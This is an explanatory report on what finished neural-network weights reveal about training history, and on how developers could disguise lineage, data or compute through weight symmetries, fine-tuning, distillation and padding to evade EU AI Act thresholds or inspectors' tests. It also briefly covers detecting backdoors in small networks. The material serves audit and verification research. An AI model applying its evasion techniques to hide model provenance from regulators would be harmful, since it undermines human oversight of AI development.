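# Disguising a model's training history: what finished weights reveal after transformation and retraining

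## What does an inspector want to learn from a finished model, and who would hide it?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers called weights, which the developer sets through training rather than by hand. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights. During training, the developer runs examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly until the outputs are close to the wanted ones. The finished weights and the architecture (the layout of layers and connections) together determine what the model does.

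A model's training history is everything that led to its final weights: the starting values, the data and their order, the amount of computation, and the training procedure. A file of weights contains no written account of this history unless the developer supplies one, and that account can be wrong. An inspector is anyone who tries to establish the history from the model, with or without the developer's help.

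### How a developer makes a model

Pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, usually accounts for most of the expense. The developer, or somebody else who has obtained the weights, then fine-tunes the model by continuing the training on far less data, for instance to make it follow instructions. The fine-tuned model is a child of the pretrained one, since its weights are the parent's weights plus a change.

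Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. This passes on the teacher's behaviour, but the two networks need not share any weights. The student may start with random weights or as an existing model with a parent of its own.

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding reading of the EU's AI Act, give an approximation for large language models of the common "dense" type, in which every weight takes part in processing every token:

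C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here P is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The guidelines give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 3.8×10⁹ × 3.3×10¹² ≈ 7.5×10²² FLOP. Another example has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, and takes 1.3×10²³ FLOP, about 1.7 times the compute for a model less than a sixth of the size.

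### Four claims about a history

Disputes over a model's past concern its lineage, its data, its compute or its procedure, and different people care about each.

A lineage claim states which earlier model, if any, the weights came from. Licensors dispute these claims most. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the typical case, in which somebody takes an openly released model whose licence restricts its use, alters it, and presents the result as independent work. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that a customer who ordered a system built on a particular base model may also want to check that the delivered model, and each later update, descends from it. The same paper notes that lineage matters for security too, because one method for detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours that a chosen input sets off) uses the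 base model's weights and works less well without them.

Disputes over a model's training data are mostly between the developer and authors, publishers or other rights holders. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. That summary will rarely show whether a particular book was in the data.

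Compute claims matter to regulators because their thresholds are based on training compute. The European Commission treats training compute above 10²³ FLOP as an indication that a model is "general-purpose" if it generates language or turns text into images or video. Of the two examples above, only the smaller model exceeds that threshold. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes systemic risk and adds duties such as model evaluations and incident reporting. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

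A model's compute total depends on its lineage. When a developer builds on existing weights, the European Commission wants the compute behind those weights included in the cumulative total. Suppose the old weights took 8×10²⁴ FLOP and the new training took 3×10²⁴. The total is 1.1×10²⁵, above the systemic-risk threshold, but a developer who conceals the ancestor can report 3×10²⁴, well below it. The compute used to train a distillation teacher need not count, although the compute used to generate non-public training data with that teacher does. A developer near the threshold therefore has some reason to describe a fine-tuned model as a distilled one. The 30% error margin that the guidelines allow is small compared with discrepancies on this scale.

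Procedure claims cover which stages the training had, in what order, and with what safety measures. They come up in proposals for international agreements on AI. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues use "verification" for any process by which states can assess each other's compliance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is easy to misuse. Its behaviour alone doesn't show whether somebody fine-tuned its safeguards away or the safeguards were never good enough, since models with either history might answer every dangerous request identically. Parties to an agreement could also dispute the other kinds of claim, since the rules that Baker and colleagues consider include disclosure of training compute, limits on weapons data and a halt to further development of a risky model.

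### What the inspector can get hold of

How much an inspector can find out depends first on access, which comes in roughly four levels.

With **outputs only**, or black-box access, the inspector sends questions to a running service and studies the replies. Some services also reveal the probability that the model gave to each token. Certain tests need those numbers, including *EverTracer* (2025), which looks for text a model has memorised. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites comparative results in which black-box tests were clearly less reliable than tests on weights, and attributes the gap to the randomness and instability of generated text.

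With the **weights only**, the inspector has the whole model but nothing to compare it with. The inspector can still measure many of its properties, including the number of parameters.

With the **weights plus a suspected ancestor**, the inspector can compare two files. Most lineage research assumes this position or something close to it. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) states the task as a yes-or-no decision about a pair: given a base model and a suspect, does the suspect derive from the base, or did somebody train it independently from scratch? (That method uses the base model's weights but can manage with only the suspect's outputs, so the levels do blur.)

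An inspector with the **weights plus training records** can check the model's training history rather than guess at it. The declarations Baker and colleagues have in mind would contain the training data and code, intermediate results, and information about how the developer used its hardware.

An inspector can sometimes gain more access to a model. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an owner first compares behaviour from outside and then, if there are enough grounds for suspicion, seeks the suspect's weights through legal channels.

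A lineage test measures how closely two models resemble each other, so the inspector needs a reference model to compare against. If the true parent is unpublished and stored on a company's servers, a search through public models will not find it, and a result of "no match" means only that no candidate on the list matched. For compute and data, there is often no reference at all. In the formula 6 · P · D, the inspector can count P in the file, but D is not recorded there, and there is no second copy of the model with an honestly recorded D for comparison. The other estimation method in the European Commission's guidelines multiplies four figures from the developer's records: the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed in actual use.

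### Hiding a history and faking one

Shang and colleagues describe two kinds of dishonest party that an inspector has to worry about. The first takes somebody else's model, changes it and releases it as new, hiding its origin. This party has the parent model's full weights and enough computing power to fine-tune them, and it may know how the lineage test works, but it lacks the parent's original training data and settings. The second points to somebody else's successful model and claims to own its parent, backing the claim with forged evidence and a model that really is a close relative, such as the grandparent.

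A test for a hidden parent must detect a faint relationship, while a test for a falsely claimed parent must recognise when two models are related but not in the way claimed. A method can do well at the first task and offer little on the second. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a score that recognises fine-tuned descendants from the weights of both models, but states that the score establishes neither ownership nor the direction of descent. If the score were the only evidence, the owner of a child model could pass it off as the parent.

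Regulation may itself give companies a reason to disguise a model's history. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies another company's general-purpose model normally becomes its provider, and takes on a provider's duties, only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A company that trained a model from scratch would therefore gain by claiming that it had only lightly modified someone else's.

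Many wrong records involve no dishonesty. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* lists omitted entries, incorrect entries and re-uploads by third parties. An inspector who finds that the declared parent differs from the measured one has found an error, but still has to find out who made it and whether it was deliberate.

Most people who alter a copied model are probably indifferent to the inspector. They fine-tune because they want a better model, and any evidence they destroy is lost by accident. A developer who knows the test and works against it is a much harder opponent. Published robustness figures largely concern the first group. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that continued fine-tuning has been the main benchmark for many of the methods that identify copied models. *EverTracer* says that, to its authors' knowledge,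 nobody had systematically studied attacks that adapt to such a test by erasing the memorised content it relies on. So a method that survives ordinary fine-tuning 95 times in 100 could still fail nearly every time against someone who knows how it works.

### How a test can go wrong

A lineage test usually computes a similarity score and compares it with a threshold. In the scheme of Shang and colleagues, two models count as family if the score reaches the threshold. A false positive is a match between unrelated models, and a false negative is a real descendant that the test misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A company about to accuse a competitor in public should worry more about false positives, while a treaty inspector might prefer some false alarms to a missed violation.

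Checking a model against many candidates makes a false match more likely than the test's error rate for a single comparison suggests. A test that wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a hundred is reasonably good for checking one candidate. But if an inspector runs it against 33 unrelated candidates and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 28%.

Closely related models can also be hard to tell apart. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models by the tokens they tend to produce. In a search with 33 candidates, it tried to trace models including DeepSeek's R1-Distill series, which are Qwen or Llama models trained further on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the search found the right family but ranked the 32-billion-parameter sibling first, with a score of 0.47, above the actual base, Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 0.46.

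Researchers often report a p-value with such results, which is how often chance would produce a result at least as striking if there were no real difference. *TokenPrint* probed DeepSeek-V3, on the teacher's side of a known distillation, through its public interface, and tested whether the distilled students stood out from other models in a cluster associated with Chinese laboratories. It used a permutation test, which randomly shuffles the group labels among the models and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. With 13 models, this happened in about 13 shuffles in 100 (p = 0.13). By convention, researchers look for fewer than 5 in 100, so the students did not stand out.

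With so few models, a modest real difference could easily go unnoticed. The 13% figure is not the probability that the students were trained without distillation, and it does not rule out distillation, which is known to have happened here.

### Three disguises and their price

The easiest way to disguise a model's origin is a function-preserving transformation, which rewrites the weights but leaves every output the same up to rounding. The simplest example is reordering a layer's internal units together with their connections. This takes no data or training, only arithmetic on the file, but afterward a naive number-by-number comparison with the ancestor may show no resemblance.

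Further training takes more compute, though still little compared with pretraining. Fine-tuning the 3.8-billion-parameter model from the Commission's example on one billion tokens would take about 2.3×10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/3,300 of the original run. Fine-tuning changes both the weights and the model's behaviour. People who copy models also prune them (delete some weights), quantize them (store the weights at lower precision) or merge them with other models, and the survey of copyright protection lists all of these alongside fine-tuning.

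Distillation into a fresh network takes the most compute of the three, because the student is trained from scratch. If a student of the same size needed only a tenth of the original tokens, its training would take about 7.5×10²¹ FLOP, some 330 times the fine-tuning run, not counting the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs. Distillation can still cost far less than developing a comparable model independently. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that US agencies gave this as a motive when they accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, a charge China denies. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cautions that similar outputs alone do not establish that one company trained on another's responses.

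Whether distillation hides a model's lineage depends on what the inspector wants to know. A student that started from random weights inherited none from another model, so *Training Leaves Traces* counts it as a correct result when its score separates distilled models from true descendants. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, however, treats unauthorised distillation as a violation for the auditor to detect. If a test calls such a student "unrelated" to its teacher, the verdict is correct for an inspector asking whether weights were inherited, but a false negative for one asking whose outputs were used in training.

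## What traces does training leave in the weights?

Two developers can train the same architecture on the same data and still get different weights, because each run starts from its own random values. Researchers have shown that, for very small networks, an inspector can infer the choices behind a model from its weights alone. There is less evidence for large language models, and it mostly concerns the random starting point and the length of training.

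### Training choices in small networks

In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained about 16,000 small image classifiers to study their weights. Each had between 20,000 and 390,000 weights. The researchers chose the settings for each run at random from five image collections, three optimizers (the rules that turn errors into weight adjustments), four activation functions (the nonlinear functions that units apply to their inputs), four ways of setting the starting weights, four batch sizes (the number of examples per adjustment) and several other options. They then trained other networks, called meta-classifiers, to take a network's weights as input and predict which setting was used to train it.

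A meta-classifier given all 92,868 weights of a fixed architecture identified five of six tested properties with fairly high accuracy, all except batch size. Other meta-classifiers were given only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random place in the network, on average about 5% of the total. From these slices, the type of initialization was the easiest property to identify, followed by the activation function and the optimizer, and then the image collection. The paper plots the accuracies without giving exact values, alongside the rates for random guessing (25% for properties with four options, 20% for the five image collections).

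The traces were in different places. The image collection showed most clearly in how sharply neighbouring values differed within the first layer's filters, which respond to edges in a picture. The optimizer showed in the biases (constants that a layer adds to its results) of the layers that process the image. Simple statistics over all the weights described the type of initialization well, and no particular location stood out.

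Which training choices are easiest to identify from the weights depends partly on the options tested. One of the four initialization types sets every starting weight to 0.1, and another draws the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it isn't surprising that a classifier can tell them apart. Language model developers differ far less in how they initialize weights. The classifier also identifies only the type of initialization, not the particular random draw. An inspector who has a working model already knows its activation function, because the model won't run correctly without it.

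Clemens (2021) looked more closely at training data using MLDS, a collection of networks that volunteers trained on their home computers. In its simplest part, each network has 4,364 weights and imitates one of five simple machines that turn input signals into output signals. The best classifiers identified the right machine from the weights with 100% accuracy. A harder part uses 100 very similar, randomly generated machines, with 136,846 weights per network. There the best classifier reached 46% accuracy and another standard method 5%, compared with 1% for guessing. Clemens used the classifiers with default settings and expects tuning to improve them.

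Clemens also tried to detect a backdoor that inverted a network's next three outputs after a particular sequence of three commands. The best classifier distinguished clean from backdoored networks with 99% or 100% accuracy for three of the machines, 71% for a fourth, and 55%, barely better than chance, for the fifth. So even among tiny networks of identical shape, how well the same methods could detect a small change in the training data varied from almost perfectly to barely at all.

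Both studies needed thousands of networks with a known history, which is the main reason to doubt that their results carry over to one large model. A meta-classifier learns to recognize the trace of an optimizer or a dataset from labelled examples, which have to resemble the model being examined. Eilertsen and colleagues trained their slice-reading classifiers on some 8,000 networks. Even a thousand training runs like the 3.8-billion-parameter example in the European Commission's guidelines would take 7.5×10²⁵ FLOP, several times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Published language models can't fill this gap because there are few of them and they differ in data, optimizer and architecture all at once, so a classifier could hardly learn which of these caused a given difference.

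A meta-classifier can also output only labels from a fixed list. If the developer used an optimizer that isn't on the list, the classifier will still output one that is. Eilertsen and colleagues note that they considered only small, plain image networks. Their classifiers also take the weights in file order, which a developer can change without affecting the model's behaviour.

### The random starting point

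A new network's weights start as values from a random-number generator, and a single number, the seed, determines all of them. If a trace of these starting values lasted through training, an inspector could recognise that two models had a common origin even if they were later trained very differently.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, looked for such a trace in the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. They fed untrained transformers sequences of random tokens and recorded which token each model rated most likely to come next. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model built like GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, a single token was the top prediction for 6.35% of the longest sequences, even though the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. With a different random seed, a different token was the top prediction for 10.2%. The effect was much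 weaker in a small model built like Meta's Llama 2, where no token was the top prediction more than 0.09% of the time.

The bias comes from an asymmetry in the activation function. A transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, use functions such as ReLU. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two unrelated random inputs start out as lists of numbers that point in roughly perpendicular directions. After ReLU, neither list has any negative entries, so the two point partly the same way.

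The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. If the values entering ReLU follow a standard normal distribution, their average afterward is 1/√(2π). The average product of two independent values is then 1/(2π), and the average square of one value is 1/2. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, is the ratio of these two:

(1/(2π)) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

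The next layer of random weights turns the shared part into a direction that depends on the seed. Li and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.31 after one such layer. Attention then increases the similarity by averaging over positions, which keeps what the positions share and cancels much of the rest. In a simplified setup with 128 positions, the similarity rose to 0.98. No common direction developed with tanh, an activation function that treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically.

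Li and colleagues argue that some of this bias outlasts training, and they built a test called SeedPrint to find it. SeedPrint runs two models on the same random inputs and records the last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which each model computes its token probabilities. It keeps the positions in the list where both models give unusually high values on average. For each of these positions, it calculates the correlation between the two models' values across the inputs. If the correlations are significantly higher (p < 0.01) than those between two tables of random numbers, the test reports a common origin. The inspector needs both models' weights to run the test, although the test compares only their internal responses.

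The best evidence comes from four small Llama-style models that Li and colleagues trained on the same text, about 10 billion tokens, in the same order. The models differed only in their seeds. Each trained model matched its own starting weights, with p-values from about 10⁻⁹ to 0.003. Four comparisons with a different model's starting weights gave p-values of 0.096 or more. A second statistical test also classified every pair correctly, though one mismatched pair had a p-value of 0.035. Eight comparisons are too few to establish a false-positive rate.

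For a larger model, they compared Llama-2-7B with models that others had fine-tuned from it. The p-value was about 10⁻⁴¹ for a finance model trained on 5 million more tokens, 0.0005 for the medical model Meditron-7B (48 billion more), and 0.002 for the programming model CodeLlama-7B (500 billion more). All three are below the 0.01 threshold. But an inspector searching through 33 candidates would need a stricter threshold of about 0.0003 (0.01 divided by 33) to keep the overall risk of a false match near 1%, and the p-values for Meditron and CodeLlama are both above that.

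The Llama comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, because Llama-2-7B and its descendants share all of Llama's pretraining as well as their random starting point, and either could explain the match. Only the small models show a trace of the seed itself surviving training, and they were trained on far less text than commercial models are.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, arguing that initialization should leave no lasting trace under modern training methods. They ran more than 6,250 training runs of image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They varied the scale of the random starting weights by up to a factor of 25 and checked whether the finished networks' accuracy still depended on that scale.

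The effect of scale on accuracy depended on the training method. Under plain stochastic gradient descent with small steps, accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although the networks fitted their training images almost perfectly at every scale. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed the gap. With Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, the gap shrank to about 4 percentage points, and with a standard, well-tuned recipe it disappeared.

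Das and colleagues explain the difference using a network with only two weights. It multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and must learn a certain product *ab*. Each weight's adjustment is proportional to the other weight, so when the steps are very small, *a*² and *b*² change at the same rate and *a*² − *b*² stays constant. Suppose the correct product is 56. A network that starts at *a* = 4, *b* = 1 ends at *a* = 8, *b* = 7, because 16 − 1 and 64 − 49 are both 15. A network that starts with both weights at 1 ends with both at about 7.5. The finished networks compute the same function, but their weights still reflect their different starting points. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, makes *a*² − *b*² shrink exponentially. Larger steps and adaptive optimizers such as Adam also erode it.

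The two papers can both be right, since they measure different things. Das and colleagues tested whether accuracy depends on the scale of the starting weights. SeedPrint measures a seed-specific pattern across hundreds of hidden outputs, which could differ between two networks with the same accuracy. Developers usually train large language models with relatives of Adam and some weight decay, and Das and colleagues found little dependence on the starting scale under those conditions. The pattern SeedPrint detects in such models is therefore probably faint. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that a model's correlation with its own starting point was small and overlapped with the correlations between unrelated models. Das and colleagues list language-model training among the most pressing settings in which to repeat their experiment.

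### Signs of how long training lasted

An inspector estimating training compute needs the number of training tokens, *D*, which the weights file does not record. Two measurable properties of the weights tend to change as training goes on, and either might give a rough estimate of *D*.

One trace is the distribution of a layer's singular values. A layer's weights form a matrix, which turns one list of numbers into another. A two-by-two matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the matrix's singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1, since it stretches one direction threefold and leaves the perpendicular direction unchanged. Each matrix in a language model has thousands of singular values, which together are called its spectrum. In a large matrix of independent random numbers, such as a layer before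 training, the spectrum has a predictable shape with a fairly sharp upper edge. Training pushes some singular values well past that edge.

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney studied this change in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They squared the singular values and fitted a power law to the upper end of the distribution of these squares, λ, with density proportional to λ^(−α). Doubling λ cuts the density to a sixteenth when α is 4 but only to a quarter when α is 2, so a lower α means a "heavier" tail, with more very large values. Good models tend to have heavy tails, so a low α is a plausible sign of thorough training, but it does not by itself indicate a long run. In the small networks that Martin and Mahoney trained, changing only the batch size could move the spectrum from nearly random to heavy-tailed. In these networks and in published models that nobody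 had disguised, they related the spectrum to how well a network had learned, but they did not calibrate α against token counts.

The other candidate is sensitivity to rounding. Developers often quantize a finished model, storing each weight in 4 bits, say, instead of 16. Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, measured how much this increases the model's loss, a standard measure of error in predicting the next token. They worked mainly with Pythia, a family of open models that comes with saved copies from throughout training. Across models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and up to 206 billion training tokens, rounding did more damage the longer a model had trained. Their explanation is that weights still move a lot early in training, so the model tolerates small shifts, while later adjustments are so fine that rounding wipes them out. With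 *P* for the number of parameters and *B* for the number of bits, the fitted law is:

increase in loss ≈ 0.017 · D^0.525 / (P^0.226 · B^5.50)

An inspector who knows *P* and *B* can measure the increase in loss and solve the law for *D*. For the 3.8-billion-parameter model, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and rounded to 4 bits, the law predicts an increase of about 0.21. If the developer had declared only a tenth of those tokens, the inspector would expect an increase of about 0.06, so a measurement near 0.21 would be reason to question the declaration.

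The estimate is fragile, though. Doubling the measured damage multiplies the inferred token count by about 3.7 under this formula, and by about 2.9 in the paper's table of predictions for a 7-billion-parameter model. The training run in the example is also 16 times as long as the longest in the Pythia data. Ouyang and colleagues found that a law of the same form fits other open models, including Llama and Qwen, but they caution that models trained in several stages may behave quite differently.

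Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of each weight adjustment, toward the end of training. Copies saved at different points in one run can therefore differ in both learning rate and tokens seen, and an analysis of those copies can confuse the two effects. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tracked rounding damage across six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage rose early on, stayed nearly level for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, and rose sharply only when the learning rate fell.

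They confirmed this in controlled runs of a 160-million-parameter model. The damage after the final reduction in learning rate was about the same whether training lasted 10 billion tokens, 100 billion, or somewhere in between, although Ouyang and colleagues' law predicts that it should have more than tripled. In other runs, where the learning rate declined gradually from early on, training length had some effect, but the peak learning rate had more. Ordinary steps late in development also changed the damage. Averaging several versions of a model reduced it, while some of SmolLM3's later training stages increased it and others reduced it.

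Rounding sensitivity therefore seems to reflect how a training run ended more than how long it lasted. All of this evidence comes from open projects and the researchers' own runs, where the token counts were known and nobody tried to disguise the training history. An inspector would need to know the learning-rate schedule before converting rounding damage into a token count for somebody else's model, and would normally have to rely on the developer for that information.

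## Which changes to the weights leave the model's behaviour unchanged?

A function-preserving transformation can change the weights that an inspector examines for traces of training. Mathematicians call a family of such transformations a symmetry. A network's symmetries depend on its architecture, and the rules are easiest to see in a network small enough to calculate by hand.

### A network with two hidden units

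Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. Its input weights are 2 and −1, its output weights are 3 and 4, and each unit applies ReLU:

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x) + 4 · ReLU(−x)

For x = 1, the first unit produces 2 and the second produces 0, so f(1) = 3 · 2 + 4 · 0 = 6. For x = −1, the first produces 0 and the second produces 1, so f(−1) = 4.

Swapping the two units, together with their weights, only changes the order of the two terms. Multiplying the first unit's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 has no effect on the outputs either, because ReLU(20x) is always ten times ReLU(2x). Both changes together give:

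f(x) = 4 · ReLU(−x) + 0.3 · ReLU(20x)

Now f(1) = 0.3 · 20 = 6 and f(−1) = 4 · 1 = 4, as before, and the outputs for all other inputs are also unchanged.

The stored numbers, listed with the input weights first, have changed from (2, −1, 3, 4) to (−1, 20, 4, 0.3). The overall norm of the weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, has risen from √30 ≈ 5.48 to √417.09 ≈ 20.42. The cosine similarity between the two lists is −0.08, even though they describe the same function.

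The activation function determines which changes preserve the model's behaviour. A factor of −10 would not work in the example, because ReLU(−20x) is zero wherever ReLU(2x) is positive. Replacing each unit with a mixture of the two also fails, because the ReLU of a sum is generally not the sum of the ReLUs. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the rules for common components. With tanh, a developer can flip the signs of a unit's input and output weights but cannot rescale them. Without an activation function, any invertible mixture of the units works if the next layer undoes it. Reordering works in any layer that applies the same function to each unit separately.

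A copy that differs from the original only in these ways is easy to expose, because it gives the same answer to every question. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, in which someone fine-tunes a model and then shuffles its hidden units. The outputs no longer match exactly and the weights no longer line up, so the simpler of the paper's tests for a common ancestor would probably miss the relationship.

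### What a transformer allows

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. In Llama-2-7B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Every layer takes its input from this list and adds its output to it. Feed-forward layers alternate with attention layers, which move information between positions.

**Feed-forward layers.** In Llama-type models, these layers have three matrices, called gate (G), up (U) and down (D):

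output = D · (σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

Here x is the input from the residual stream, σ is the activation function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit owns one row of G, one row of U and one column of D. If a developer reorders the rows of G, the rows of U and the columns of D in the same way, the output stays the same.

Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units in each feed-forward layer, which allows 11,008! ≈ 10^39,700 orderings. Each of the 32 layers can have its own ordering, so the whole model has more than 10^1,270,000. An inspector can match up the units or put them in a standard order instead of trying every ordering.

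A developer can also multiply a unit's row of U by any nonzero number and divide its column of D by the same number. Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that the gate has to stay fixed. With Llama's activation function, SiLU, doubling a gate value from 1 to 2 raises SiLU's output from about 0.73 to about 1.76, a factor of 2.4. The factor is different for other gate values, so no single correction in D can compensate for all of them. The activation function also rules out mixing hidden units with one another.

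**Attention.** An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. At every position, each head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. How closely one position's query matches another's key determines how much of the second position's value the head passes on. The head then multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, the output matrix, and adds it to the stream.

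The attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so doubling a head's queries and halving its keys leaves the scores unchanged. More generally, a developer can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix, as long as they apply the inverse to the key matrix. The value and output matrices form a second pair that can be changed in the same way, and the developer can also reorder the heads. With a head width of 128, as in Llama-2-7B, each pair would have 128² = 16,384 numbers that a developer could choose almost freely.

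Rotary position encoding removes most of this freedom for queries and keys. Llama and Qwen models use it to make attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. This rotation comes between the query and key matrices, so a change to both cancels only if it has the same effect before the rotation as after it. Stretching the horizontal axis by 2 does not, because the point (1, 0) ends at (0, 2) if the stretch comes before a quarter turn but at (0, 1) if it comes after. Rotating the plane, or scaling it equally in all directions, has the same effect in either order.

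Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that, apart from special cases, the only query-key changes that still preserve behaviour under rotary encoding are rotating and scaling each pair of dimensions. A head of width 128 has 64 pairs, each with one angle and one scale, so the number of free parameters drops from 16,384 to 128. Rotary encoding does not affect the value and output weights, so they can be changed as freely as before.

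Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. To leave the model's behaviour unchanged, every query head in the group must cancel any change to the shared keys. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) find in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that this leaves one pair of invertible changes per group, instead of one pair per head. Both restrictions apply to models that combine grouped queries with rotary encoding.

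**The residual stream.** Rotating the residual stream requires a matching change to every matrix that takes input from the stream or adds to it, because the stream carries the same entries from the first layer to the last. A rotation of 4,096 entries has 4,096 · 4,095 / 2 ≈ 8.4 million free parameters.

Normalization, a step before each layer that keeps the numbers in a stable range, complicates the rotation. Llama's version, RMSNorm, divides the list by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by its own learned gain. The rotation doesn't affect the divisor because it preserves the list's length, and therefore its root mean square. For example, a quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and both have length 5. But the rotation does mix entries that have different gains. If the matrices that follow absorb the gains first, the rotation leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

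GPT-2's normalization also subtracts the average of the entries, which a quarter turn changes from 3.5 to −0.5 in the same example. Most rotations therefore change the model's behaviour unless the developer alters this step too. In *Privacy from Symmetry*, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) wanted users to be able to rotate their data before sending it to a server, so they gave each normalization step one gain for all entries and removed the subtraction. Their modified transformer computes the same function under any rotation.

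A mixture-of-experts model replaces a single feed-forward layer with many, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A developer can reorder the experts without changing the model's behaviour if the router's weights are reordered to match. A layer with 256 interchangeable experts has about 10^507 orderings. The developer can also reorder the hidden units within each expert.

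The model's last step, the softmax function, turns one score per token into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A developer can therefore add the same row of numbers to every token's row in the output matrix, which the survey by Zhao and colleagues lists as a shift symmetry. An inspector would notice this change from the raw scores but not from the probabilities alone.

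### Six transformations that a test must withstand

Zhu and colleagues list six transformations that disguise a Llama-type model without changing its outputs. Any test that compares weights should at least work on models altered in these ways.

| | Change | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Reorder the entries of the residual stream | Same order throughout the model |
| T2 | Reorder the hidden units of the feed-forward layers | Each layer can have its own order |
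| T3 | Rotate the residual stream | Same rotation throughout, with gains absorbed |
| T4 | Rotate the queries and keys of a layer | Must be compatible with any rotary encoding |
| T5 | Replace the normalization gains | New gains are nonzero and the next matrices compensate |
| T6 | Scale the up matrix and divide the down matrix | The factor is nonzero |

T1 is a special case of T3, since reordering the entries is one kind of rotation (or reflection). T4 needs a correction for Llama models, because they use rotary encoding, which Zhu and colleagues leave out of the attention formula in their proof that the outputs stay the same. In those models, most of the rotations that T4 describes would change the outputs, and only rotations within each rotary pair would leave them unchanged.

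The paper says its list of six changes may not be exhaustive, and it does omit several. It leaves out reordering heads or experts, as well as invertible changes to the value and output matrices, which are the largest remaining freedom inside a rotary attention head. T6 scales a whole feed-forward layer by one factor, although every hidden unit could have its own. A test that has passed only these six could still fail against a combination that includes the omitted changes.

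### Changes of size

These transformations keep the number of weights the same, but a developer can also change the size of a network without affecting its outputs. In the two-unit example, a third unit with input weight 7 and output weight 0 contributes nothing. A developer could also split the first unit in two, giving both an input weight of 2 and dividing the output weight of 3 into 1 and 2. An extra layer also has no effect if the matrices that write its results to the residual stream contain only zeros.

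After such a change, an inspector can't compare two files number by number, because the matrices have different shapes. The parameter count *P* also becomes a less reliable input for the compute formula, since a padded model has more parameters than were used in training. Padding would make the compute estimate too high, so a developer trying to stay under a regulatory threshold is unlikely to use it, but it could help disguise a model's ancestor.

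The simplest padding, a column of exact zeros in a trained matrix, is easy for an inspector to find and delete. Two units with the same input weights and opposite output weights cancel exactly, but the inspector has to compare units with one another to find them. If someone trains the padded model again, the extra units can start to contribute, and deleting them would then change the outputs.

### Exact algebra and rounded numbers

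The equalities above hold in exact arithmetic, but computers store rounded numbers. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits.

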